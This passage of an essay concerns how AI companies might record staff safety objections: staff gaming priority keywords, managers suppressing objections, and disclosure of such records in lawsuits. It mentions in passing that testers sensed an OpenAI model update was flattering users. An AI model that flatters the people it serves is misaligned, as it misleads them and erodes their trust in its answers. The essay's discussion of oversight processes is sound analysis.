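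Staff will also learn which words get attention. If every objection that mentions bioweapons reaches the board within a week, staff will start mentioning bioweapons in unrelated complaints. Giving priority to objections with a checkable prediction would reduce this, because an employee who keeps predicting things that don't happen will build up a poor record. But it would favor people who are good at writing predictions over, for example, a new tester with a vague sense that something is wrong. The testers who thought OpenAI's flattering update felt slightly off had little more than that, so someone should help people in their position fill in the form.

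Managers can distort the record too. ICAO warns that departments can become so focused on meeting safety targets that they forget what the targets were for. A manager whose bonus depended on having few open objections would have a reason to discourage them or close them early.

The hardest risk to control is disclosure in litigation. In an American lawsuit, the other side can usually demand relevant internal documents. After an accident, a lawyer would search the record for anyone who had predicted it, and jurors might not hear about the hundreds of predictions that did not come true. The SAFE AI Act would increase this risk by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. An entry urging the company to slow down along with its rivals might also interest the consumers who are suing over the alleged slowdown pact.

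A cautious legal department might therefore tell staff to raise their concerns by phone. It might also run the reviews through lawyers, which could keep some of the analysis confidential but would make it harder for engineers to learn from. Neither approach reliably keeps disputes out of court. Sutskever's memo about Altman came up in Musk's lawsuit, and it presented only one side of the argument. A company that had recorded the same complaints as they arrived, along with its answers, could at least have shown what it did about them.
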